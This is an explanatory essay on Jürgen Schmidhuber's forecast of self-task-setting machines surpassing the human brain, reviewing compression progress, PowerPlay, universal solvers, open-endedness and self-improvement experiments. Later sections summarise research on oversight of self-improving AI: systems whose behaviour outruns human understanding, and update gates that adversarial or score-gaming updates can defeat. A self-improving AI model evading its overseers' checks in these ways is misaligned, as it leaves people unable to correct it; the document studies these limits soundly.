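# Machines That Set Their Own Tasks and the Forecast That They Will Outpace the Human Brain Within Decades

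## What the forecast says

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist who has worked on learning machines since the 1980s. His laboratories in Germany and Switzerland produced long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that Google, Apple and others built into speech recognition and translation. On 20 January 2012 he gave a short talk at TEDxLausanne. The transcript, *When creative machines overtake man* (2012), contains a forecast about machines that set their own tasks. He has made versions of this forecast before and since.

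A self-generated task is a problem, goal or experiment that a learning system sets for itself rather than receiving from people. Schmidhuber likes to compare this to the way a baby learns how the world works by moving its hand and watching what changes, without an adult proposing the experiment. He told the Lausanne audience that the artificial versions so far were "little case studies", but that within a few decades machines of this kind would have more computing power than the human brain. He expected large consequences.

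He also sketched what would drive such a machine. It keeps a compact record of everything it has sensed, and the record gets shorter when it discovers a new regularity. The amount saved, called compression progress or the "wow-effect", rewards the part of the machine that chooses actions. That part learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions without being given the right answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more reward. Such a machine will tend to look for patterns it has not yet learned but could learn soon.

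Schmidhuber spent much of the talk on objections. Some people accept that computers will become faster than brains but say they lack general problem-solving software. He replied that his laboratory had already developed mathematically optimal universal problem solvers, but conceded that these were not yet practical. As a practical example, he cited neural networks that had won contests, including one in traffic-sign recognition where humans came second. This is weak support for a claim about general ability, because the universal solvers existed only as mathematics and the traffic-sign network had learned one narrow task.

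He gave no year for when creative machines will overtake people, but he said his daughters would spend a substantial part of their lives in a world where the smartest things are not human. They were born around 2000 and can expect to see 2100, which sets a rough limit on the date. He also mentioned 2040, a date he drew from an apparent acceleration in human history.

### How the dates have moved

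Schmidhuber had forecast dates for the hardware well before Lausanne. In a 2003 paper, *The New AI*, he extrapolated from the great moments of computing history, but warned that this was a naive guess driven by wishful thinking. Two papers from 2006 go into more detail: *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, and *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), a survey for an anniversary meeting of AI researchers. He returned to the subject in a 2017 essay, Scientific American's *Falling Walls*. All four extend a trend in computer speed, and most use price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys.

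| Year and source | Speed-up he assumed | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, *The New AI* | Moore's law (steady growth in chip power) | The fastest computers match a brain | 2015 |
| 2006, *New Millennium AI* | About 1,000-fold per decade | Some computers match a brain | 2015 |
| | | Single machines approach all human brains combined | 2030 to 2040 |
| 2006, *Celebrating 75 years of AI* | About 1,000-fold per decade | Many computers have substantially more power than a brain | Around 2020 |
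| | | Supercomputers equal 10,000 brains | 2031 |
| 2012, Schmidhuber | 100 to 1,000-fold per decade | Creative machines exceed human brains | "In a few decades" |
| 2017, Scientific American | Tenfold every five years | Rather cheap networks the size of the human cortex | In 25 years |
| | | Cheap computers equal all 10 billion human brains | A few decades after that |

The forecast dates vary partly because they refer to different machines. The fastest supercomputer reaches a given speed long before a cheap computer does, and Schmidhuber has meant each at different times. In Lausanne he said that computers faster than brains would arrive "soon" and that creative ones would take "a few decades". The longer estimate probably refers to machines that a laboratory could afford to leave running their own experiments, but he did not say so explicitly.

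He has also lowered his assumed rate of progress. In 2006 he assumed that computing power grows a thousandfold per decade, which multiplies it by about 30 million over 25 years. Since at least 2017 he has assumed tenfold growth every five years, which multiplies it by 100,000 over the same period. The change matters a great deal for the grander milestones but hardly affects the early dates. He put the supercomputers of 2006 at roughly 1 percent of a brain, so they needed a hundredfold increase, which takes seven years at the faster rate and ten at the slower one.

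The two papers of 2006 do not quite agree either. One forecasts a machine equal to ten thousand human brains in 2031, and the other forecasts one equal to all human brains combined at some point between 2030 and 2040. Even on his own assumptions of one brain in 2015 and thousandfold growth per decade, a machine would equal only about 30 million brains in 2040, roughly one two-hundredth of the six billion or so people alive in 2006.

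The 2017 essay is easier to check. The largest LSTM networks then had about a billion connections, and he wanted more than 100,000 billion, his figure for a network the size of the cortex. At a tenfold increase every five years, closing that gap takes 25 years, until about 2042. If such a network counts as one brain, matching ten billion brains takes another 50 years, until the early 2090s. That is long for "a few decades", but it still falls just within the lifetimes he had in mind in Lausanne.

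### From computers to robots

In the years after the essay, language models such as ChatGPT became the best-known form of AI. A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of human writing to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Many researchers concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can learn to do more or less anything a person can, was close. Schmidhuber also thinks AGI is close, but he doubts that larger language models are the way to reach it. In an interview for the Chinese outlet Jazzyear, Tian Siqi's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2024), he said that making present language models bigger has little to do with AGI that learns the way humans do, since babies learn without downloading the web.

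His objection is partly technical. On a podcast in June 2026, he separated prediction from decision-making and placed language models under prediction (The Information Bottleneck, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, 2026). A month later the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him whether a language model by itself leads to AGI, and he answered with "a clear no" (transcript in StationLM, *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber*, 2026). He would accept a similar network as one component, which could serve as a world model that predicts what will follow from an action. A second network, the controller, would try out sequences of actions on the world model, pick the one with the best predicted reward, and carry it out. The results would then improve the world model. The controller can also set its own tasks by choosing experiments for what they teach.

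The rest of his objection concerns robots. In a November 2024 talk for the Spanish bank BBVA, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that AI "behind the screen" works well but AI in the physical world does not work well at all. He said no robot could play football like a twelve-year-old or repair the wiring in a house. When someone in the audience asked about machines overtaking people, he said that an AI superhuman at basically everything could still take "months, if not years". The remark sounds half like a joke, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a date.

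By the summer of 2026 Schmidhuber was calling robot hardware the main obstacle. He told Kantrowitz that over 30 years computing had become about a million times cheaper, while walking robots had improved by perhaps a factor of three. He recalled a baby-like robot called iCub that invented its own experiments some twenty years ago. After three experiments, a tendon in one of its fingers broke and a technician had to fix it. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026, in Der Spiegel) reported his view that the true leap will begin when an AI can navigate the real world as well as a human. Robots could then operate the machines that build more robots. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, from September 2026, Schmidhuber wrote that self-improving software had become practical, but that full self-improvement will also require self-improving hardware.

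The emphasis has changed since 2012, when the hardware in the forecast was computing power, which was growing steeply. He now finds hands and tendons lacking. He offers no comparable trend for these, but hopes to see the problem solved in his lifetime.

### Four claims in one

The forecast packs together four claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched:

1. Machines will set their own tasks.
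2. Doing so will make them ever more general.
3. Their hardware will exceed the brain's.
4. Together, these developments will give machines greater cognitive capacity than people within decades.

Machines can set their own tasks to varying degrees. A simple case is self-play, in which a system supplies its own opponents or tasks during training. A chess program that plays against copies of itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, and nobody has to write exercises for it. In a more ambitious version, one part of the system, the proposer, makes up problems, and another part, the solver, tries to solve them. People may still have fixed the rules of the game or the kind of problem. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

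Yang was also worried about verification, calling it the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. A proposer can produce endless problems, but the solver learns something useful only if it can find out which of its answers are right. A verifier is a mechanism that does this reliably. In mathematics, a proof checker can do it, and in programming, one can often run the code and see whether it gives the required output. Nothing comparable exists for an essay or a business plan.

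The claim about generality is stronger. Schmidhuber has held it at least since *POWERPLAY* (2011), his design for a system that keeps adding tasks its present version cannot solve. In the BBVA talk he made it comparative, saying that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will not become as smart as AIs that have it. In principle, one can test this by training two systems with the same amount of computing, one on tasks from people and the other on tasks it sets itself. The claim could easily turn out false even if machines constantly invent tasks. A program that composes and solves harder and harder sudoku puzzles is setting its own tasks, but it may be learning nothing except sudoku.

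The hardware comparison needs a common unit, usually FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs per second. A brain estimate is the FLOP/s that would be enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. Schmidhuber's own figures are rough. In the Scientific American essay, he estimates that ten billion brains together perform at most 10^30 operations per second, or at most 10^20 each. In the StationLM transcript, he mentions 10^18 in passing. The two figures are consistent because the larger one is an upper limit, but at his rate of progress a factor of 100 moves the crossing date by ten years.

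FLOP/s, a measure of speed, is easy to confuse with training compute, the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^22 operations in 10 million seconds, or a little under four months. A computer a tenth as fast would take just over three years. A large training run is therefore little evidence that any single machine is as fast as a brain.

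A computer could have a hundred times the FLOP/s of the highest brain estimate and be used only to multiply numbers. It would satisfy the hardware claim but have no more cognitive capacity than a pocket calculator, which already multiplies faster than any person. Even with a good learning program and a robot body like iCub's, the computer might learn slowly, because its experiments would stop whenever a finger broke. Some abilities also don't require that much hardware. An ordinary laptop beats every human at chess with far fewer operations per second than either of Schmidhuber's figures for the brain.

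Software turns computing power into ability, and it is the subject on which the early papers are most confident and least specific. In both 2006 papers, Schmidhuber wrote that he was convinced theory and software would keep up with the hardware. In *Celebrating 75 years of AI*, he predicted problem-solvers better than most if not all humans "in many domains of commercial interest", and called this a trivial prediction because so many experts would agree. This claim is weaker than one about cognitive capacity in general, and it leaves open how much manual skill should count. If cognitive capacity means the ability to think and learn, a robot's failure to do a plumber's work is evidence against the forecast if the robot cannot learn the work even with good hands, but not if poor hands are what prevent it.

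Different kinds of evidence bear on the different claims. Mathematical theory can show that a machine with a certain reward would keep inventing tasks, though often only by assuming unlimited computing time. Controlled experiments can show whether real systems do so, and whether they become more general or get stuck. Testing the hardware claim requires both estimates from neuroscience and records of computer speed and price. Much of the evidence on the claim about cognitive capacity within decades is indirect, coming from surveys of experts, patterns in history, and models that convert computing power into dates. The behaviour of AI systems in use is more direct evidence. But those systems learned largely from human writing, so even if a machine surpassed people at every intellectual task, that alone would not show that it did so by inventing its own tasks.

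## Theories of machines that set their own tasks

A machine that sets its own tasks needs a rule for choosing them, because most possible tasks are either too easy to teach it anything or too hard to learn. One simple rule is to reward surprise. The machine predicts what it will sense next, and the worse its prediction, the more reward it earns. Schmidhuber built a curious system on this principle in 1990. But static on a television never becomes predictable, so a machine rewarded for its prediction errors will tend to keep watching it.

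### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gave the formula for the reward he later described in Lausanne, which pays a machine for getting better at prediction rather than for being wrong. A program called the compressor writes the machine's history in as few bits as it can. Compression and prediction go together, because a machine that can predict most of its history only has to store the exceptions. Whenever the compressor improves, the machine earns

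reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

where C is the number of bits the compressor needs for the history. Suppose the record takes up 1,000 bits, and the machine then discovers that all the falling objects in it obey one law. If the record shrinks to 700 bits, the reward is 300. Once the law is in the compressor, watching more objects fall earns nothing.

The machine earns no reward from static either, because it cannot compress 1,000 bits of pure noise into fewer bits. In a dark room, it compresses its record to almost nothing straight away and then has no more bits to save. Both situations become boring, although by the usual mathematical measure of information static is full of surprise and the dark room has none.

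Both compressors have to work on the same history. If another 500 bits of observations arrived while the machine was learning, its full record might grow from 1,000 bits to 1,100 despite the discovery, and comparing those two totals would penalize the machine for the extra observations.

The total reward a machine can get from a fixed record is limited. If the shortest possible description of a 1,000-bit record is 600 bits, the total reward is at most 400, however many separate discoveries the machine makes. To get more, it must act to obtain new data with regularities it has not yet learned, which is why it invents experiments. It cannot calculate how much is left to find, because no general method exists for finding the shortest description of given data.

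Testing a compressor on the machine's entire history is slow, so the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. The reward for any one activity also falls as the machine masters it, and traditional reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the best behaviour when that happens.

It is less clear whether the reward leads to useful abilities. The formula only counts the bits saved, so a pattern in the wallpaper gets the same reward as a law of physics if it saves as many. Schmidhuber assumed that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and he deliberately ignored the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat". The assumption is plausible for a baby, which will have to live in the surroundings it explores, but less so for a machine with access to endless learnable trivia.

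### PowerPlay

Compression progress defines a goal but not a way of reaching it. *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber's design for a solver that keeps adding tasks, is an actual procedure. It searches for pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to the solver. One round goes like this:

1. A search program generates a candidate pair and gets a limited time to test it.
2. It checks that the present solver fails at the new task.
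3. It checks that the changed solver succeeds at the new task and still solves every earlier one.
4. If the pair passes, the changed solver replaces the old one and the task joins the list. If not, the search moves on to another pair.

Although the machine has to search for tasks as well as solvers, it may not have to wait long for its next success, because it is free to pick an easy task. The search favours task-solver pairs that have short descriptions and are quick to check, so early tasks can be trivial, such as copying the input to the output. Such tasks stop counting as new once the solver has a skill that covers them. A task can also include limits on time and memory, so solving an old problem faster counts as a new task.

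The method guarantees only that every completed round leaves the solver able to do at least one more task without forgetting any earlier ones. Retesting old skills may take much of the computing time, unless the solver consists of separate modules and changing one leaves most of the others unaffected. A looser variant allows some forgetting as long as average performance on the earlier tasks does not fall.

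Nothing guarantees that the next pair will turn up soon, or that the tasks will matter to anyone. A solver could pass every check by adding entries to a lookup table, such as answering 9 when shown 4711 and 3 when shown 4712. The old solver fails at each new entry, and the new one gets it right without forgetting anything. The preference for pairs that take little computation to find discourages this only when a general rule takes less computation to find than the next entry. Schmidhuber called it a "biologically inspired hope" that such a machine would find tasks set by other people easier and easier, but he proved only that the list of solved tasks gets longer, which is a weak sense of "increasingly general".

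The design also requires every task to have its own verifier. That suits moving a robot arm to a target without hitting anything, but not writing essays.

### Universal problem solvers

The universal problem solvers are more ambitious. Schmidhuber mentioned them in Lausanne in reply to people who thought the software was missing, and he described three of them in his 2006 survey.

AIXI, a learning agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, starts with a very broad mathematical class of hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions. It weights each hypothesis and predicts with the weighted sum. It then works out which sequence of actions has the highest expected reward up to some horizon, carries out the first action, and starts again. If the class of possible worlds allows any agent to do well in all of them in the long run, AIXI's average reward approaches that of an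 agent that knew from the beginning how its world works. No computer can run AIXI, because the list of hypotheses is infinite. A computable version exists, but it may be slower by an enormous constant factor.

Hutter's fastest algorithm handles any well-defined problem. It spends part of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the problem correctly within a certain time, and it concentrates on the programs with the best proven bounds. Its running time is at most

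(1 + ε) × (time of the fastest program) + c

where ε can be as small as one likes and c is the same for every instance of the problem. On large enough instances c hardly matters. On the instances people care about it may matter a great deal, since, as Schmidhuber conceded, c "may be huge".

Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, which contains a formal description of its hardware, its software, its goal, and what is known about its surroundings. A proof searcher looks for a proof that rewriting some part of the software would serve the goal better, and the machine makes the change only if the searcher finds one. The machine can also rewrite the searcher this way. Until the first proof is found, it runs its original software.

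These results answer the objections that general problem solving has no precise meaning and that no algorithm could do it even with unlimited time. They don't help predict when machines will outpace the human brain. If the overhead c were 10^25 operations, a computer performing 10^18 operations per second would get through it in about four months. If c were 10^40, the same computer would need more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. At Schmidhuber's rate of a tenfold speed-up every five years, the wait for a computer that could do it in four months would be 75 years. If c were 10^100, that wait would be 375 years. The theorem holds for all three values of c. No amount of hardware is enough to run AIXI itself, and the Gödel machine could run indefinitely without finding its first useful proof.

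In 2008 Schmidhuber asked why his own programme should build curiosity into machines if a universal solver would discover by itself whether curiosity is useful. He answered that the solvers' theoretical running times hide a constant overhead. Because of it, a machine limited to, say, ten trillion operations per second would take too long to learn from scratch that it should explore. This is a good reason to study self-generated tasks, but it depends on universal solvers being impractical, so they can't also be evidence that the software the forecast requires is nearly ready.

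### Open-ended systems

Compression progress measures what is new to the machine. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, put the judgment in the hands of an outside observer. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, consider any system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, proofs or ways of playing a game. The observer studies the artifacts so far and tries to predict later ones. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing everything up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

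- **Novelty:** for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- **Learnability:** for any t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Seeing more of the history always helps.

Television static soon stops being novel, because once an observer has learned its statistics, the expected error stops rising. If someone keeps switching the television to random, unrelated channels, what it shows stays novel but isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

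Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, incomprehensible to a mouse and familiar to an alien with vast knowledge of aviation. Observers can't establish from a finite run that novelty will never end, so Hughes and colleagues also describe systems as open-ended up to some time limit. They put the limit for AdA, an agent trained on a huge family of simulated games, at about a month of training.

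Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended. They define superhuman AI as a system that does a wide range of tasks better than any human can. Humans make discoveries, so such a system would have to make them too. They argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot do so endlessly, because an observer who can model the dataset will eventually stop being surprised. A bigger dataset is unlikely to fix the problem, because books and papers preserve the results of discovery but seldom the whole process, including failed guesses and repeated experiments. Hughes and colleagues think it would be faster to let the system run that process itself. They don't rule out a sufficient dataset, but they think nobody is likely to be able to collect it efficiently in advance. They also concede that the argument weakens when developers keep retraining a model on new data, or when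 users give it new material to work with.

If discovery is one of the tasks a superhuman system must do, such a system is open-ended almost by definition. The paper's substantive claim is that fixed data is an inefficient way to build one, and it supports this with arguments rather than measurements. Its conclusion is also weaker than Schmidhuber's, because a system can meet its definition of open-ended without choosing its own tasks or being general. The paper counts the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that experts could neither foresee nor exhaust, yet people had chosen the one game it played.

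Under this definition, a machine that overtakes people stops being open-ended for human observers if its inventions become too complex for them to learn from, however inventive it remains. A more capable observer might still find it open-ended.

Hughes and colleagues treat this as a safety problem, since people cannot oversee a system whose behavior they cannot follow. Open-ended systems often lack a well-defined objective that a designer could adjust, and they are "increasingly unpredictable by design". Better engineering could not remove this kind of unpredictability, because the novelty condition requires it. The danger grows when the system acts in the real world while it explores. Hughes and colleagues want such systems to alert people to unexpected and possibly important results, but they consider it an unsolved problem to steer one without ending its open-endedness.

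In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) object that existing open-ended systems mostly vary the tasks within one environment or one family of games, and reuse whole skills instead of breaking them down. They define open-endedness by what a system can build from a small set of basic operations, such as comparing or retrieving, and rules for combining them. For example, a machine that can compare two neighbouring numbers, swap them and repeat can sort a list of any length. By this standard, a solver becomes more general when it gains an operation that makes many new combinations possible, so the lookup table that satisfies PowerPlay would do badly. The idea that a small set of operations could cover an unlimited range of worlds is still a hypothesis.

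### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, make a more practical argument for leaving human data behind. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, AI developers have used up most of the human data that can improve a strong system, or soon will, whereas the data a system generates by acting can improve as the system does. They cite the theorem prover AlphaProof, which started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs from human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

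Silver and Sutton also see a problem with human judges. If an expert scores a cake recipe only by reading it, the system can never learn that a strange-looking recipe is delicious. It can learn this if someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call this kind of reward grounded because it measures what an action caused. They think a system without such rewards will inherit its teachers' errors. One trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and only experiments could have corrected it.

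Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind mastered simulations with precisely defined rewards but not the open-ended problems of the real world. They respond that the real world offers many usable signals, such as exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels. A user could state a goal such as getting fitter, and a neural network could combine the relevant signals into a reward.

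They include less about how long the signals take to arrive. A proof checker can respond in seconds, but a fitness plan takes months to show results and a climate policy takes decades. Faster computers barely shorten those waits, so AlphaProof's hundred million proofs are a poor guide to how quickly a machine could learn medicine by experiment.

In the fitness example, the person still sets the goal. Learning from experience overlaps with inventing one's own tasks, but a system can learn from experience without inventing tasks. The term self-improvement is similarly ambiguous. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require only that the learning loop run repeatedly without continuous human supervision, and they allow outside teachers and verifiers. They argue that such a loop is useful because a model learns less and less from human feedback as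 it approaches human level.

### A proof that self-generated theorems can multiply

Mathematics is the easiest place to study the loop in theory, because a proof checker can serve as the verifier. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse a proposer that suggests theorems and a solver that tries to prove them. They picture all theorems as points in a graph, with links between theorems of similar difficulty. Their main result needs five assumptions:

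- The system starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs it knows.
- Training works. After enough examples, the solver proves nearly all theorems drawn from the same source, each with a success rate of at least p.
- For any solver of the given type, the success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The proposer can find the neighbours of any theorem.
- The graph is infinite and well connected, so that a fixed share of the links of any finite group of theorems leads out of the group.

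The loop then proceeds in small steps. If the solver succeeds at a theorem with rate p, it succeeds at a neighbouring one with rate at least p/2, so it will probably prove the neighbouring theorem within several tries. The checker confirms the proof, and the new theorem joins the training data. Chen and Li prove that under these conditions the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds, with high probability if each round of training is reliable enough.

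Connectivity matters because the solver can only expand through links to theorems it does not know. In a long chain, where each theorem has two neighbours, an unbroken stretch of any length has just two links leading out, so the connectivity assumption fails and the solver can expand only at the ends. In an endlessly branching tree where each theorem has four neighbours, more than half the links from any finite group lead outwards, if each member's links are counted separately. If the solver fails to master 5 percent of its training theorems in such a tree, Chen and Li's formula guarantees long-run growth of about 18 percent per round, which doubles the total roughly every four rounds. If it fails to master more than 12.5 percent, the formula does not guarantee any growth.

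Nobody knows whether real mathematics looks more like the tree or the chain. The assumptions about difficulty and connectivity are also hard to satisfy together. Adding links makes the graph better connected, but eventually a link joins an easy theorem to one that needs a new idea. The growth is per round, not per year. In the worst case, the number of starting theorems the system must draw for each training example also grows exponentially, reaching about 170 after a hundred rounds at a 5 percent error.

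The count of proved theorems has the same weakness as PowerPlay's list of tasks. A solver could achieve exponential growth in the count with ever more complicated arithmetic problems, and experimental systems of this kind have tended to generate needlessly convoluted theorems. Chen and Li propose a second measure, which also counts theorems within a few steps of those the solver can prove. This measure favours a solver whose knowledge is spread across different areas, and they design a proposer for it. Their proof of exponential growth is for the simpler proposer and does not cover diversity.

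### Limits set by the verifier

Chen and Li's solver has a perfect checker. When a language model has to judge its own answers, the quality of its judgment limits what it can gain. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measures this gain with the generation-verification gap, which is roughly how much a model's answers improve when it gives more weight to those it rates highly. If selecting among its own answers raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 70 percent, the gap is 0.10. The method needs some variety in the answers and a judge that can tell good ones from bad. A model that is already right 99 percent of the time can gain at most 0.01, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle ones that it also misses when judging.

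*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) presents a related model of the training process. It includes a possible way past the limit, called cross-improvement, in which the language model does not have to rely on itself alone. According to the paper, current methods improve a language model only on tasks similar to those it trains on. That restriction may matter more than the limit for a forecast about general ability.

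When a system changes itself repeatedly, even rare errors of judgment add up. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a classifier that sorts proposed updates into safe and harmful ones. The paper assumes that the two kinds partly resemble each other, and that the risk of accepting a harmful update must shrink fast enough for the total risk to stay finite. For example, if the risk for each update is 1 percent divided by the square of the update's number, the total stays below 2 percent over an endless series. To become that strict, the classifier must also reject more and more good updates, and the total improvement stays bounded. A verifier that can prove an update safe is not subject to this limit, because it can accept some good updates with no risk of accepting a harmful one.

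*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if updates can be arbitrary programs, no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. This holds even if the standard of improvement is perfect. The proof constructs an update that contains the gate's program and runs it on the update itself. The update then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Making the gate random does not help, and hiding it only makes such an update harder to find.

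The result assumes that programs may run without a time limit and that updates can depend on the gate. It concerns the worst case, so it does not show that self-improvement is impossible or even unusual, and it does not apply to a gate that consults a person. It does reveal a limitation of the Gödel machine, which never accepts a false improvement because it requires a proof. By the measure of success that Moser and colleagues use, any gate of that kind misses infinitely many real improvements.

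Time limits restore the guarantee, but only for what the gate can measure within them. In an example from Moser and colleagues, the first program can solve all ten tasks, but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. The gate correctly measures a higher test score each time. After five updates the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve with unlimited time has fallen from ten to five. An occasional test with a longer time limit would expose the loss.

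*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, ranks verifiers from most to least reliable, starting with proof checkers, followed by models trained to judge answers, and then a model's confidence in its own answers. Self-improvement has been strongest where the verifier is most reliable, though the survey presents this as an observation, not a law. The more reliable verifiers also cover fewer kinds of task. A proof checker handles only formal statements, while a model can report its confidence about anything. A machine that sets itself ever more varied tasks will therefore keep encountering some for which its verifier is weak.

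## Experiments with machines that invent their training tasks

The earliest experiments with self-generated tasks used small simulated worlds, where a task might be a spot to reach or a slope to climb. Language models later made it possible to write tasks down, and most recent work uses these models.

### Simulated worlds

Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, ran Schmidhuber's task-adding procedure on a recurrent neural network, whose connections form loops that carry information from one step to the next. The system could vary both the task and the strengths of the network's connections, but people had fixed the type of network and the tests a new task had to pass. The network accumulated skills, often reusing parts of old ones. The experiment showed that the procedure works on a real network, but it did not show that the skills were useful.

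Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, measured usefulness by also giving the system tasks of their own. Two controllers, called Alice and Bob, take turns moving the same simulated body. Alice does something and stops. Bob must then either repeat it from the same starting point or undo it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, the rewards are

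Alice: γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob: −γ × t_B

where γ is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the steps that Alice left over. Suppose they have 80 steps between them. If Alice stops after 10 and Bob fails, Alice earns 60γ. If Alice stops after 30 and Bob fails, Alice earns only 20γ. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob cannot yet do, and earns nothing once Bob is as fast. When Bob only has to repeat what Alice did, the task is always possible, because Alice has just done it.

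In a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice moved on from tasks with one object to tasks with two and then three. Bob then needed fewer attempts to learn the experimenters' task of reaching a flag. A simulated worm learned to collect apples sooner with self-play than with other exploration methods, although one of them did about as well in the end. Sukhbaatar and colleagues counted only attempts at the target task, not self-play. In one of the worm experiments, self-play took up 75 percent of the training steps, so the results show that it reduced practice on the target task, but not that it reduced total computing. The benefit shrank when Bob learned bad habits from self-play, such as leaving off a light that Bob needed. People built the worlds and used only ones where the system could reverse its actions or start again.

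*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and Clune, 2019) generated obstacle courses for a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world, varying the types of obstacle and their difficulty, and trained walkers on them as it went. It solved many courses that defeated both direct training and a control method that trained walkers on a direct series of progressively harder versions. This supports the idea that self-generated tasks can lead to abilities that training on the final task misses. But people had chosen the kinds of obstacle, and every skill was a way of getting past them.

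### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model act as both proposer and solver, with the execution of programs as the verifier. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one. Given the input 3, it outputs 7. The model can practise on this in three ways:

- **Deduction:** The solver sees the program and the input 3, and has to predict the output.
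- **Abduction:** The solver sees the program and the output 7, and has to find an input that produces it. Any input that works is accepted. If a program squares its input and the output is 9, both 3 and −3 are correct.
- **Induction:** The solver sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program. It sees only half of the pairs, and the other half test its program, so a lookup table of the visible answers fails.

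A round of training has four steps:

1. The proposer sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a program and an input that differ from them. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python, the programming language, runs the program. The system discards any program that crashes, uses a forbidden software package or gives different outputs on two runs.
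3. The solver attempts the tasks, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model using the rewards from both roles.

Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program, which did nothing except return its input.

The solver's reward depends on whether its answer is correct. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

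proposer's reward = 0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise

Suppose the solver attempts each task eight times. The proposer gets a reward of 0 for a task the solver never solves and 0.75 for a task it solves twice (r = 0.25). The reward is 0 again for a task it solves all eight times, because the solver has nothing left to learn from it.

The formula gives higher rewards for harder tasks as long as the solver sometimes succeeds, although Zhao and colleagues describe this as rewarding moderate difficulty. Four successes in eight attempts give a reward of 0.5, and one success gives 0.875. The reward also depends on how often the solver succeeds now, rather than on what it has learned, which is what compression progress measures. For example, a program could scramble its input thoroughly and output a digit from 1 to 8. A solver that guessed would be right about one time in eight, so the proposer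 could receive a high reward for a task from which the solver learns nothing.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Zhao and colleagues started from a version specialised in code, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best rival trained on human-made problems used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6.

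That rival started from a different version of Qwen2.5, however. Grouping the results by starting model gives a more mixed picture:

| Starting model | Before training | Best result with human-made problems | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, code version | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general version | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Training on self-generated tasks gave better results in one comparison, and training on human-made problems did in the other two. The models trained on human-made problems also used different training methods and mostly practised only coding or only mathematics, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of who made the tasks. The results do show that a model can improve roughly as much from tasks it makes itself as from thousands of problems that people collected.

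There is better evidence that the skills carried over to other subjects. The code version practised only on programming tasks but gained 15.2 points in mathematics and 5.0 in coding. Models that trained on human-made coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger models also gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. All of these models had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, so the practice may partly have helped them use mathematics they had already encountered there.

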